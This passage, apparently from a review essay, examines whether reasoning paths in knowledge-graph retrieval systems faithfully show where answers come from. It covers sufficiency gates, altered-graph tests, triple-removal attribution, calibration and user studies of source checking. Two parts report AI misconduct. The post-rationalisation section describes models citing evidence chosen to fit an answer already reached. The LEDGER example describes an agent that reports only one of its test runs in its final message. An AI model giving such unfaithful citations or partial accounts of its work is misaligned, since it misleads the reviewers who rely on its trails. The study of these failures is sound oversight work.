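The marks improved accuracy whenever the graph still supported an answer, with the largest gain, 7.55 points, in the swapped version. When the path was severed, they lowered accuracy by 8 points. For example, if the triple linking France to the euro is missing, no triple in the graph gives the currency. The program still marks the triple linking Paris to France because it is relevant, and the mark prompts the model to answer.

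Many of these "wrong" answers may well be true. A model that answers "euro" after the path is severed is right about France but gets no credit, because the benchmark scores whether the evidence supports the answer. The drop therefore reflects an increase in unsupported answers, which are not necessarily false.

The sufficiency gate deals with the problem by scoring the graph as a whole. If c is the estimated probability that the graph supports an answer, and τ is a threshold, the rule is:

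- if c < τ, output "Insufficient information"
- if c ≥ τ, let the model answer

The researchers trained the gate on pairs of intact and severed graphs to score the intact graph in each pair higher. They set the threshold using 300 other questions. The gate raised accuracy on severed paths to 67.85%. Average accuracy over all five versions was 62.78%, compared with 57.17% for the graph alone. The gate also rejected some graphs that contained the answer. With look-alike distractors, accuracy was 2 points lower than with no marks or gate.

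A system can score high on severed paths by refusing often, so a high score there means little by itself. Another system in the study scored 69.86% on severed paths but only 31.33% on intact graphs.

The biggest weakness of the gate's result is that the gate may have learned to spot the phrase "Unknown entity", which appeared in about 99% of the severed graphs, instead of a missing link. Real gaps don't come with such a label. Pham and colleagues reply that their comparison is sound because the model received identical triples with and without the gate. That is true, but the phrase could still explain the gain.

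The study also used one source of questions and one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for the comparison in the second table. The model always had "Insufficient information" as an option, and without it, the model might answer more often when it shouldn't.

### When the graph is false and the model knows better

In the swapped version, the French franc is scored as the correct choice. This is a sensible way to test whether a model uses its evidence, but a system with a perfect score would give a real user a false answer.

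A model that follows the false triple has a faithful trail, because the path to the French franc shows where the answer came from. An inspector who checks that path will find the triple that needs correcting. If the model instead answers "euro" from parametric knowledge, the answer is right but its trail is misleading. A trail that shows the full path ends at the franc, which doesn't match the answer. If the trail shows only the step from Paris to France, a reader may think that the graph also supplied the currency.

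The same conflict occurs in real graphs that nobody has altered. Wikidata listed Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos for years after the company had moved to San Jose. A model that followed the graph would have given a wrong answer that was easy to correct. If it had relied on more recent training data instead, it would have been right, but no trail would have shown why.

Which behaviour is better depends on how often each source is right when they disagree. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the graph is right 70 times, the model 20 times, and neither 10 times. A system that always follows the graph gets 70 right, and one that always trusts the model gets 20. Picking the right source each time would get 90, but nothing in the two answers shows which one to trust. The model might well do better than the graph on company headquarters, where one audit found most of the triples out of date. Guo,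 Shomer and colleagues write in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* that irrelevant retrieved facts lower accuracy, and that relying too much on the graph suppresses the model's own reasoning.

For an auditor, recording the disagreement is more practical. The system can query the model once with the graph and once without it, and store both answers. A trail that lists "Los Gatos" from the graph, "San Jose" from the model and "San Jose" as the answer given is accurate even though the path does not support the answer. It also flags the old triple for the graph's maintainers. This method requires one extra call to the model, and it detects a conflict only when the model's answer without the graph differs from the graph's.

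### Three path systems on altered graphs

In the 2026 Milan master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro created such conflicts for Think-on-Graph, Reasoning on Graphs and graph-constrained reasoning, all described earlier. The thesis used 1,462 WebQSP questions and replaced the labelled answers wherever they occurred in the graph.

There were four levels of change. The model that wrote the replacements was given an example in which Benjamin Franklin becomes Thomas Washington (slight), Yi Zhou (significant) or Benjamjam Franklerford (comical). At the fourth level, most answers became meaningless eight-character strings. The answering model was told to rely only on the paths and warned that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible.

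The table shows what GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answered when given each system's paths. Figures are percentages of all questions, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Graph | Graph-constrained reasoning: graph's answer | Real answer | Neither | Reasoning on Graphs: graph's answer | Real answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | – | 13 | 80 | – | 20 |
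| Slight change | 64 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 30 |
| Significant change | 52 | 11 | 37 | 39 | 20 | 41 |
| Comical change | 63 | 10 | 27 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Meaningless strings | 24 | 21 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 58 |

With graph-constrained reasoning, the model followed a slight change on 64% of the questions, so most of its answers depended on the graph. It still gave the real answer on 10% of the questions, although the instructions told it not to use other knowledge. With Reasoning on Graphs, it gave the real answer about twice as often. One system's prompt puts the instructions after the paths and the other's puts them before, which may explain part of the gap.

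On the altered graphs, the system had retrieved a path counted as correct before giving 70% to 86% of the answers that differed from the graph's, so most of these failures were not failures of retrieval. Dell'Oro counted a path as correct if it contained the shortest route from the question's entity to a labelled answer. Some of these paths may not have fitted the question, but this is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

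A stronger model may follow an altered graph less often because it knows more. When the graph contained meaningless strings, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the real answer on 57% of questions with Reasoning on Graphs, compared with 35% for the nano version. But the full-size model was tested on only 86 questions because of the cost.

With Think-on-Graph, nearly all of the nano model's correct answers seem to have come from parametric knowledge rather than the graph, which a normal test would not reveal. In the runs where the model found a path, 29% of its answers matched the labels on the unaltered graph. When the graph contained slightly altered answers, 33% of its answers were still the real ones and only 2% were the altered ones.

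Think-on-Graph found no path for about 77% of the questions with the nano model and for about half with the full-size model, and the thesis leaves the cause to later work. Other researchers got far better results from the system, so something in this set-up probably didn't suit it, and it would be unfair to judge the system's design by its results here.

The "neither" columns are also hard to interpret. They grow as the changes get stranger, so altering a graph can confuse a model as well as reveal where its answers come from. WebQSP's labels are also often incomplete. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the models gave without a graph and the labels marked as wrong, and found 44 acceptable.

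### Removing one triple at a time

These experiments measure how often a system's answers depend on its graph, but an inspector checking one disputed answer needs to know which triples that answer depended on. Two recent systems estimate this by removing parts of the evidence one at a time and asking the model the same question again.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to multiple-choice medical questions. Its system finds the shortest path between the medical terms in a question, turns it into text and gives it to the model. It then removes a single entity, a single relation or a whole triple, and counts how often the chosen option changes.

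One question is about a baby with underdeveloped lungs, caused by too little amniotic fluid, which in turn resulted from missing kidneys. The model has to choose whether to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The path was:

pulmonary hypoplasia → is risk factor for → persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn → has risk factor → oligohydramnios

The path links underdeveloped lungs to too little amniotic fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension. With the full path, the model chose "an association". Without persistent pulmonary hypertension, it chose "a sequence". The system therefore presents that condition to the user as the most important one for answering the question.

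The right answer is "a sequence", because doctors call this chain of effects the Potter sequence. The most influential part of the path had pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and removing it corrected the mistake. An importance score therefore shows that part of a path affected the answer, but not that it was good evidence.

In the same example, removing only the relation "has risk factor" also changed the answer, but removing the whole triple that contains it did not. If the model needed that fact, both removals should have changed the answer. Deleting only the relation leaves a broken phrase in the text, and the model may have reacted to that rather than to the missing fact. Removing whole triples partly avoids this problem.

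Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, an April 2026 paper from Deutsche Bank, score changes in free-text answers. If a₀ is the answer with all the evidence and aₚ is the answer without part p, then:

importance(p) = 1 − similarity(a₀, aₚ)

Similarity measures how close the two answers are in meaning and equals 1 if they mean the same thing. The system then divides every score by the highest one, so the most influential part always scores 1.

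The table works this through for the mascot question, with invented similarities.

| Triple removed | New answer | Similarity to "2014" | Importance | Divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants) | "I can't identify the team" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| (San Francisco Giants, won, 2014 World Series) | "2012" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| (San Francisco Giants, won, 2012 World Series) | "2014" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
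| (San Francisco Giants, won, 2010 World Series) | "2014" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The triple with the 2014 title gets a low score even though removing it makes the answer wrong, because a text comparison rates "2012" as very similar to "2014". Checking whether the answer changed, as KGRAG-Ex does, would be better for questions with short factual answers.

Dividing by the highest score can also mislead. If no removal changes the answer by more than 0.02, the part whose removal changes it most still scores 1. An inspector needs the original scores to see that no part had much effect.

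Li and colleagues report that their scores identify important evidence better than an earlier method that removes words or sentences from text. Removing entities gave an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for removing words. But nobody knew which parts the model had used, so the researchers counted a part as important if its meaning was similar to the answer's. By that standard, the triple that identifies Lou Seal's team might not count, because it contains nothing about 2014. The F1 therefore measures agreement with a guess about which parts mattered, and the researchers acknowledge that using similarity may bias the evaluation.

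### When a backup hides a dependence

Removing one triple at a time fails if the graph supports the answer in two ways. The earlier question about the country where Lou Seal performs has one route through his team (triples a and b) and one through the ballpark (triples c and d):

ab + cd

Removing any one triple still leaves a complete route, so all four triples get an importance of zero. A careless reader would conclude that the answer didn't depend on the graph.

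Removing two triples together reveals the dependence if the pair breaks both routes, as a and c do. But the number of possible tests grows quickly, and 20 triples already have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. A system that finds the alternative routes first can limit its tests to the combinations that break all of them.

Duplicate entries for the same entity cause a milder version of this problem. In one of XGRAG's examples, a story's graph has separate entries for "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch". If the software removes one, the others still contain much of the information. Li and colleagues merge such entries before testing. Without this step, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41 on one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears".

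Parametric knowledge can also act as a backup. Even if a tester removes all four triples, most models can still answer that the San Francisco Giants play in the United States. The unchanged answer would show that the model didn't need the graph, but not that it answered without using the graph the first time. To check whether it used the graph, the tester can change "United States" to "Canada" in both b and d. If the answer becomes "Canada", the model was using the graph.

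Testing whether an answer depends on the path takes a manageable amount of computation for a disputed answer, but a lot if done for every answer. KGRAG-Ex averaged about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for a method that removes pieces of text. Repeating each test to allow for random variation would multiply the number of calls.

### Paths chosen to fit the answer

A model can also arrive at an answer first and then search for evidence that seems to match it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation. They studied systems that cite documents, but a path shown beside an answer plays much the same role as a citation.

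A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. If the model got the answer from the document, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model already had the answer and only found a matching document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reader sees the same output in both cases. A model that matches words carelessly might cite a document that only mentions Berlin, such as one about its nightlife.

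To test for this, the researchers used Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, and about 1,400 real search questions. After the model answered the questions once, they took short phrases it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents. A phrase on its own is not evidence for the answer. They then asked the questions again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

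| Document that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57%" of citations. That figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

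The test also can't show that the answers came from parametric knowledge. A model could read the answer in one document and then cite another just because it contains the same words. In a relevant document, the added phrase might seem to complete the surrounding text. The results do show that one model from 2024 often cited documents because they contained matching words. Wallat and colleagues call for tests on more models.

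Some graph systems post-rationalise by design. When Paths-over-Graph searches for a path to an answer that the model has already guessed, the path can't have produced the guess. The separately prompted explanations in Reasoning on Graphs carry a similar risk. Graph-constrained reasoning is better because it makes the model write the path before the answer, but a model that already favours "Mobile, Alabama" may still choose a path that ends there.

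A triple is harder to misuse than a document in one respect, because it states a relation and not just a name, so software can reject a path that merely mentions Berlin. But a large graph often has several paths between the question and the right answer, so a system that starts from the answer can pick one that looks convincing.

The planted-phrase test would be easy to adapt. A tester could delete the triple that records the Giants' 2014 title and add one that records them as participants in the 2014 World Series, which doesn't show that they won. If the system still answers "2014" and now presents the new triple as its evidence, it is attaching paths because they lead to its answer, even when they don't support it.

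## Automatic checks on a path and what a pass means

Altering the evidence and rerunning the model takes many model calls per answer, which is hard to justify for routine answers. Ordinary software can check every path with much less computation and without calling the language model. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested two such checks. The derivability check tests whether an answer follows from the retrieved facts, and the consistency check tests whether those facts contradict each other. Both require knowledge of what the relations mean, which people can write down as rules or software can learn from data.

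### Deriving an answer from family facts

CLUTRR, a benchmark of generated family stories, comes with rules about kinship. One of them is that the father of your sibling is your own father:

sibling, then father → father

Suppose a story contains two facts:

- (Ada, brother, Ben)
- (Ben, father, Carl)

To work out how Carl is related to Ada, software replaces "brother" with the more general "sibling", applies the rule and derives "father", so the check passes. If the second fact is missing, no rule connects Ada to Carl and the check fails. This check has to produce an answer, and an inspector can redo every step, whereas the gate that Pham and colleagues trained only estimates whether a graph supports an answer.

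The check helps weaker models most. When Jwa and colleagues deleted a fact that the answer needed, three small models still answered about 60% of the questions instead of abstaining. Two of the largest open models in the study answered 21% to 25% of them.

Even written rules contain assumptions. If Ben is Ada's half-brother, Carl may not be her father. About 47% of the CLUTRR questions allow a similar reading involving step-relatives or in-laws. The derived answers matched the labels on over 99% of the questions, but the benchmark's creators used the same rules to produce the labels, so the match shows that the answers follow the rules, not that they are true of real families. On a sample of questions, GPT-5 matched 44.7% of the labels when it could reply that the facts were insufficient, and 89.0% when the prompt also included the rules.

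### Learning what a question asks for

Nobody has written such rules for most graphs, so for WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions, Jwa and colleagues had software learn them from training questions that came with formal queries.

One test question is whom Vladimir Lenin married. The software finds the ten most similar training questions and takes the chain of relations from each one's query, giving more weight to closer matches. A chain that leads from a person to a marriage record and then to the spouse gets 89% of the weight. The software follows this chain from Lenin to Nadezhda Krupskaya.

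The check passes on WebQSP if three conditions hold:

1. The winning chain has at least 60% of the vote.
2. The software can test every added condition that at least half of the voters share, such as "male" for a question about a brother.
3. Something at the end of the chain meets those conditions.

The settings for Complex WebQuestions are stricter on the vote, at 80%, and draw on 20 similar questions.

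A pass now depends on a prediction about what the question means. On WebQSP, 743 of 1,628 test questions passed, and the predicted chain and conditions matched an annotated reading of the question for 79.3% of those. For the rest, the software successfully ran a query that differed from the annotated ones. The method also depends on having seen similar questions. Of the 63 test questions whose chains never appeared in training, four passed, and all four derived answers were wrong.

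Leaving out a condition was a more common mistake than choosing the wrong chain. Of the 158 wrong answers that passed on WebQSP, 103 came from a correct chain, and 69 of those included all the labelled answers plus some extra ones. For the mascot question, for example, the software may derive 2010, 2012 and 2014 and pass all three if the similar training questions don't contain the word "last". If they do contain it, the check fails because the graph extracts in this study leave out dates, so the software can't test the condition.

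A pass also doesn't guarantee a complete answer. If a question has three answers and retrieval drops the triple for one of them, the other two still follow from the remaining triples. Jwa and colleagues deleted one fact from each of 1,438 WebQSP contexts, and 419 of them still passed the check. Running the same query on the whole graph and comparing the results exposed all of these losses. This comparison is easy to add for anyone who keeps a snapshot of the graph, but it can't detect facts missing from the graph itself.

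### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

A forgotten condition usually lets in extra answers, so the number of derived answers is a useful warning sign. Jwa and colleagues combined this count with the check in a "precision gate", which returns the derived answer only if the check passes and there is exactly one answer.

They thought of this gate after seeing some of the test results, which could have made it look better than it was. In October 2026 they therefore wrote a plan, fixed the gate and its target precision of 80%, and only then selected new questions to test it on. In the table of results, "right" means that the derived answers matched the whole set of labelled answers, though many of those labels are wrong or out of date. The counts in the first row are calculated from the published percentages.

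| Rule for answering | WebQSP: right | Wrong | No answer | Complex WebQuestions: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check passes | 181 | 41 | 278 | 90 | 55 | 1,356 |
| The check passes with exactly one answer | 79 | 9 | 412 | 70 | 3 | 1,428 |

Of the answers that passed the check alone, 81.5% were correct on WebQSP and 62.1% on Complex WebQuestions. Also requiring a single answer raised these figures to 89.8% and 95.9%, but the system then answered only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions. With so few answers, the higher precision figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 81.7% to 94.5% on WebQSP and 87.0% to 100% on Complex WebQuestions.

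Whether the stricter rule is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On WebQSP, the rule avoids 32 wrong answers but withholds 102 right ones. If a right answer earns one point, the stricter rule scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 3.2 points (102 / 32). A wrong answer could easily be that harmful in a decision about someone's benefits, but probably not in response to a baseball question. On Complex WebQuestions, the rule avoids 52 wrong answers and withholds 20 right ones, so it scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points.

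The single-answer rule also excludes whole kinds of questions. A complete list of a person's children can never pass if there are two or more. On the Complex WebQuestions test set, no question with a comparison or a superlative passed the check with a correct answer.

The questions that pass the precision gate are also easy for a strong model. On those from the WebQSP test set, the derived answer was right 91.3% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning was right 90.6% of the time when it read the same facts. With accuracy this close, the gate's main advantage for an auditor is that the answer comes from a query anyone can rerun, and no language model has to write it.

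### Looking for a contradiction

The derivability check doesn't detect contradictions. If the family story also contained the false claim that Ada is Ben's parent, it would still imply that Carl is Ada's father, so it would pass. In the CLUTRR tests, Jwa and colleagues added contradictions of this kind to contexts, and 99.9% of those contexts passed.

The consistency check compares each fact with what the other facts imply about the same two entities. Here the other facts imply that Ben is Ada's brother, so Ada cannot be his parent. With the kinship rules, the check caught at least 99.8% of the planted contradictions and raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of the consistent contexts.

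Software can learn which relations go together without being given rules. It takes many random walks through the graph and, for each kind of path, counts the relations stored between the two ends. A fact is suspicious if its relation almost never appears between the ends of such a path. In a CLUTRR example like Ada's, the learned score for the false fact was 0.0008. This version caught 83% to 100% of the planted contradictions, depending on the benchmark and type.

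These detection rates are a misleading guide to real use. The check needs a second path between the two entities, which nearly all the planted contradictions created but real evidence rarely contains. Jwa and colleagues deliberately select a small set of facts for each question, about 15 on average for WebQSP and 19 for Complex WebQuestions. Only 2.5% of the facts between named entities in these sets had a second path to compare with.

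Another rule, which needs no second path, flags two different values for a relation that normally has only one, such as place of birth. It applied to a further 2.2% of the facts. For the remaining 95%, "no conflict found" means only that the software had nothing to compare.

Even where a second path existed, the learned check flagged 27.6% of the facts that nobody had confirmed to be errors. The researchers had set its threshold to flag only 1% of consistent contexts, but most of those contexts had no second path, so they could not trigger this part of the check.

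The researchers tested the check on errors that nobody had planted by building denser sets of facts around 25 confirmed errors and 905 facts with outside support. The check barely distinguished errors from true facts, with an AUC of 0.52 (0.5 is chance). Language models had labeled the errors by comparing the facts with Wikidata. When GPT-5 judged the facts again, the number of errors changed, but the check still did no better than chance.

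Retrieving more facts creates more second paths but doesn't solve the problem. SubgraphRAG, another retrieval system, supplies up to 100 facts per question, and 92.7% of its WebQSP contexts contained at least one fact with a second path. But when Jwa and colleagues planted a reversed fact in 165 of these contexts, the check flagged 1.2% of them, the same share as before.

### False facts that become the path

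The most serious failure occurs when the graph already contains a false fact and the software selects it for the path. Jwa and colleagues simulated this by replacing the relation or object of a needed fact before selection. The table shows the share of affected questions for which the system returned a wrong answer and neither check flagged a problem.

| Benchmark | What they replaced | Undetected wrong answers |
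|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | A relation | 97.9% |
| PathQuestion, about people in Freebase | An object | 41.1% |
| WebQSP | An object | 43.1% |

The consistency check caught none of the replaced facts on PathQuestion and two of 1,132 on WebQSP, so better detection doesn't explain the lower figures for those datasets. The other questions that avoided an undetected wrong answer did so for different reasons, for example because the software didn't select the false fact or because no answer followed from it.

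A version of the mascot question shows why such errors are hard to catch. Suppose the graph lists Lou Seal as the mascot of the Kansas City Royals and no longer links him to the Giants. The path leads from Lou Seal to the Royals and then to their latest title, so it yields an answer and passes the derivability check. The consistency check would catch the false link only if the selected facts contained another path between Lou Seal and the Royals that contradicted it, which is unlikely because the two are unrelated. An out-of-date fact, such as Roku's old headquarters, could pass for the same reason.

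The single-value rule is more useful when the true fact remains in the graph next to the false one. When the researchers gave a single-valued relation a second value in the WebQSP graphs, the check caught 63.9% of the cases.

Jwa and colleagues recommend presenting a passing answer as derived under the predicted relations, with no conflict found of the kinds the checks can detect, rather than as verified. That wording is accurate, but "no conflict found" may still reassure a user who doesn't know how rarely the consistency check has anything to compare. A record could also include the number of facts the check could judge, which would often be zero.

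### Scores in place of a pass or fail

A system can also give each answer a confidence score. To measure how well calibrated the scores are, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and the share that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports severe overconfidence in a plain graph-based system using GPT-3.5. In the one-hop setting for WebQSP, 34.0% of the system's answers were right and its calibration error was 64.6 percentage points, which is consistent with an average confidence of nearly 99%.

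Their method, Ca2KG, has the model answer the question three times. The first prompt is an ordinary one. The second tells the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and the third that it was wrong because the model misused them. A final step gives each candidate answer a score under each of the three prompts and combines them:

score = average × (1 − (highest − lowest))

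In one example, the model first gives "Argentina" as the capital of Argentina, then "Buenos Aires" twice. Buenos Aires gets scores of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80. The average is 0.70 and the spread is 0.18, so the combined score is 0.70 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.57. Argentina gets 0.25, so the system outputs Buenos Aires.

These numbers don't follow the method's printed instructions, which score each answer by the share of the three attempts that gave it. By that rule, Buenos Aires would get 0.67 under all three prompts, the spread would always be zero, and the procedure would amount to a vote among three attempts.

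With Ca2KG, accuracy in the same WebQSP setting rose to 76.9% and the calibration error fell to 19.6 points. When Ren and colleagues removed both of the prompts that challenge the model, the calibration error rose only to 24.5 points, so most of the reduction from the plain system came from something else in the set-up.

The method assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if it survives a challenge. This is reasonable for careless mistakes like "Argentina", but all three attempts use the same model and the same retrieved facts. If the graph places Roku in Los Gatos, the model may well give that answer three times and receive the highest possible score.

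Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, score the path as well as the answer. Their example question is the name of Snoopy's brother. A path that follows only the sibling relation leads to Spike and Belle, and adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike. During training, software scores each path by how many of its end points match the labelled answers:

path confidence = (0.5 + matching end points) / (1 + all end points)

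The first path scores (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.5 and the second (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. A small model learns to predict these scores for new questions, and the main model receives each path with its score. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the calibration error on WebQSP was 3.1 points, compared with 19.6 when the model used paths from Reasoning on Graphs. On Complex WebQuestions, it was 17.9 points, compared with 27.4.

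A reader could tell from a low score that the sibling path is too broad. But the score depends only on where a path ends, so a path with the wrong meaning can score as high as one with the right meaning. In the question about the newspaper *Khorshid*, the one-hop path to the paper's own language ends at the labelled answer. If it ends nowhere else, it scores 0.75, the same as a path that goes through the region and ends only at that answer.

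*Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of answers instead of a single score. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sizes the set so that it contains a right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual guarantee requires new questions to resemble those used to choose the size, and it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. If an answer counts as right when it matches the label, the guarantee is only that the set contains a labeled answer at the chosen rate, even if some labels are wrong.

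### Whether the deciding facts reached the reader

The graph can support an answer well even when the answer's trail lacks the fact that decided it. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for this problem in answers to numerical questions about companies. Software applies the same written condition to three sets of data: everything in the graph, the facts the system lists as support, and the facts it delivers with the result. Each set gets a verdict of positive, false or unknown.

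One condition selects company announcements with an unusual market reaction, defined as a return of at least 2% in either direction or a trading volume at least 1.5 times normal. Two of the 21 findings in the system's first release had qualified because of their volume, but their explanations included only the return, so a reader could not have confirmed them. The graphs had still passed a standard test of their structure. In the audit, both explanations came out as "unknown", then changed to "positive" once the researchers added the missing volumes.

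Nasir and colleagues also applied the audit to waiting times at English hospitals and other providers in August 2026. The condition was that at least 92% of patients on the waiting list had waited no more than 18 weeks. If N is the number within 18 weeks and T is the total, the software tests:

T > 0 and 100N ≥ 92T

Using whole numbers avoids rounding errors at the threshold. Of 532 providers, 91 met the condition and 441 did not. One more provider was on the official list but had no records in the data file, and its verdict remained "unknown". Software that treated the missing numbers as zeros might have reported a failure.

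People write these conditions in advance, so the software doesn't have to infer what a question means, which the checks by Jwa and colleagues must do. But it can audit only the questions that somebody has written a condition for. The audit also assumes that the condition is right and that the numbers in the graph are true. When the researchers corrupted the data for one stock market in 12 ways, their full set of checks caught ten. They missed a changed number that still met the condition, and a false source whose links and identifiers agreed with each other.

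A real error of the first kind could be just as hard to notice. The data recorded the main Pakistani share index at 157,496.1 on both 12 and 13 March 2026, but the regulator's reports give 154,421.43 and 153,866.17. The researchers found this discrepancy by checking the original reports, which the automatic audit doesn't do.

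## How people use trails to find errors and decide what to trust

A trail can make it much quicker to check original sources, as the researchers did for the share index. Someone who doubts an answer can read a few short statements and look up whichever seems doubtful, instead of researching the whole question again.

People can catch errors by checking evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. One question asked how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked a source, noticed the mistake and got the right number. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those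 they had checked sources.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested something closer to a reasoning path, links that opened a window showing the steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about data. A useful trail should make correct claims seem more accurate to readers and incorrect claims seem less accurate. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the links than without any explanation. Participants in another rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the links than with program code or no explanation.

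### An outdated stadium name

Sun and colleagues use the question about the Phillies' spring-training stadium to show how a trail could help someone correct a graph. Once a user, an expert or another model questions the answer, "Bright House Field", the system goes back through its paths and singles out this one:

Phillie Phanatic → team → Philadelphia Phillies → arena stadium → Bright House Field

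The system traces the error to the last triple, which it flags as outdated because the stadium's name has changed. The user can then ask the model to correct the triple and answer again. The correction also improves the graph for later questions.

The stadium became Bright House Field in 2013, Spectrum Field in 2017 and BayCare Ballpark in February 2021. The 2023 paper calls "Spectrum Field" the old name, although it came after "Bright House Field". A user who corrected the triple to "Spectrum Field" would replace one outdated name with another.

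The Phillies still train at that stadium, so only the name in the triple is out of date. The right repair is to rename the stadium's entry and keep the earlier names as alternatives. Creating a new entry for the new name would leave the graph with two entries for one stadium. The benchmark's label also uses an old name, "Bright House Field", so a system that gave the current name would be marked wrong.

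The path still helped by narrowing the problem to one link. But someone first had to suspect the answer was wrong, and the path didn't include the new name or the date of the change. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often users find the faulty triple or correct it properly.

### What a reader can find in the path alone

Readers can find some errors by comparing the path with the question and the answer, but finding others requires the stored snapshot, an outside source or another run of the model.

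| Problem | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The path answers a different question | A path for where Edgar Allan Poe died leads to his birthplace | Compare the path with the question |
| A condition has no triple | Nothing shows that Nawaz Sharif was prime minister in 1999 | Compare the path with the question |
| The path stops before the answer | The path ends at the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the answer is "Pennsylvania" | Compare the path with the answer |
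| Retrieval missed a link | The path leads to the Giants' 2012 title instead of 2014 | Search the snapshot |
| A triple is out of date | Roku's headquarters are in Los Gatos | Check an outside source |
| The model did not use the path | The model recalls "2014" from training | Alter the path and run the model again |

The errors a reader notices also depend on what they already know. A Phillies fan would probably spot the old stadium name, while someone who doesn't follow baseball would have no reason to question it. Readers are most likely to need a system's help on unfamiliar topics, where they are also least likely to notice a false triple.

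### Starting from the conclusion

Trails are harder to read when the system is an agent, a language model that carries out a longer task by running programs, editing files and using other tools. An agent's log can contain hundreds of events in chronological order, most of which have little to do with any one conclusion.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, an August 2026 paper, describe software that reorganises such a log so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work backwards. Its graph has three layers:

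- Trace records are copies of the messages, commands and results from the session.
- Evidence nodes group related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, making changes or checking results.

Labelled links join the nodes. For example, "produces" connects a command to the file it created, and "supports" connects evidence to the claim it justifies.

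In one of two worked examples, an agent added a function to the NetworkX software library. The first version of the function passed a test. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran a second test. The agent mentions only one passing run in its final message, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see how much of the agent's claim the tests support.

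Ordinary software extracts the trace records, but a language model groups them and chooses the links above them. Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so a "supports" link is a claim that needs checking. They describe the graph as "an aid to review, not a replacement for presenting source evidence". Reviewers can open the original records from the graph.

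The evaluation consists of the two worked examples. Nobody measured whether reviewers find more errors, or find them faster, with LEDGER than with an ordinary log.

### Few readers open the evidence

A trail can expose an error only if somebody reads it. In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. They didn't know that Theta was right half the time. Four of Theta's eight answers came with three links to sources.

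Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one for each of the four answers. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

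Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded even less checking in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot questions of their own and rated how much they trusted its answers. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked a citation in only 193, just under 10%. A "check" meant moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, so participants may have read the sources even less often.

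People may also check less because they know they can check. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot. The equivalent for a graph would be checking a triple against the page it came from, which can reveal an extraction error but not a mistake on the page itself.

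### Irrelevant evidence can still raise trust

If readers rarely open the evidence, they may trust an answer just because it comes with some. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants rated answers from Google's AI search on nine topics. Some answers had no references, some had valid ones, and some had broken or invented ones.

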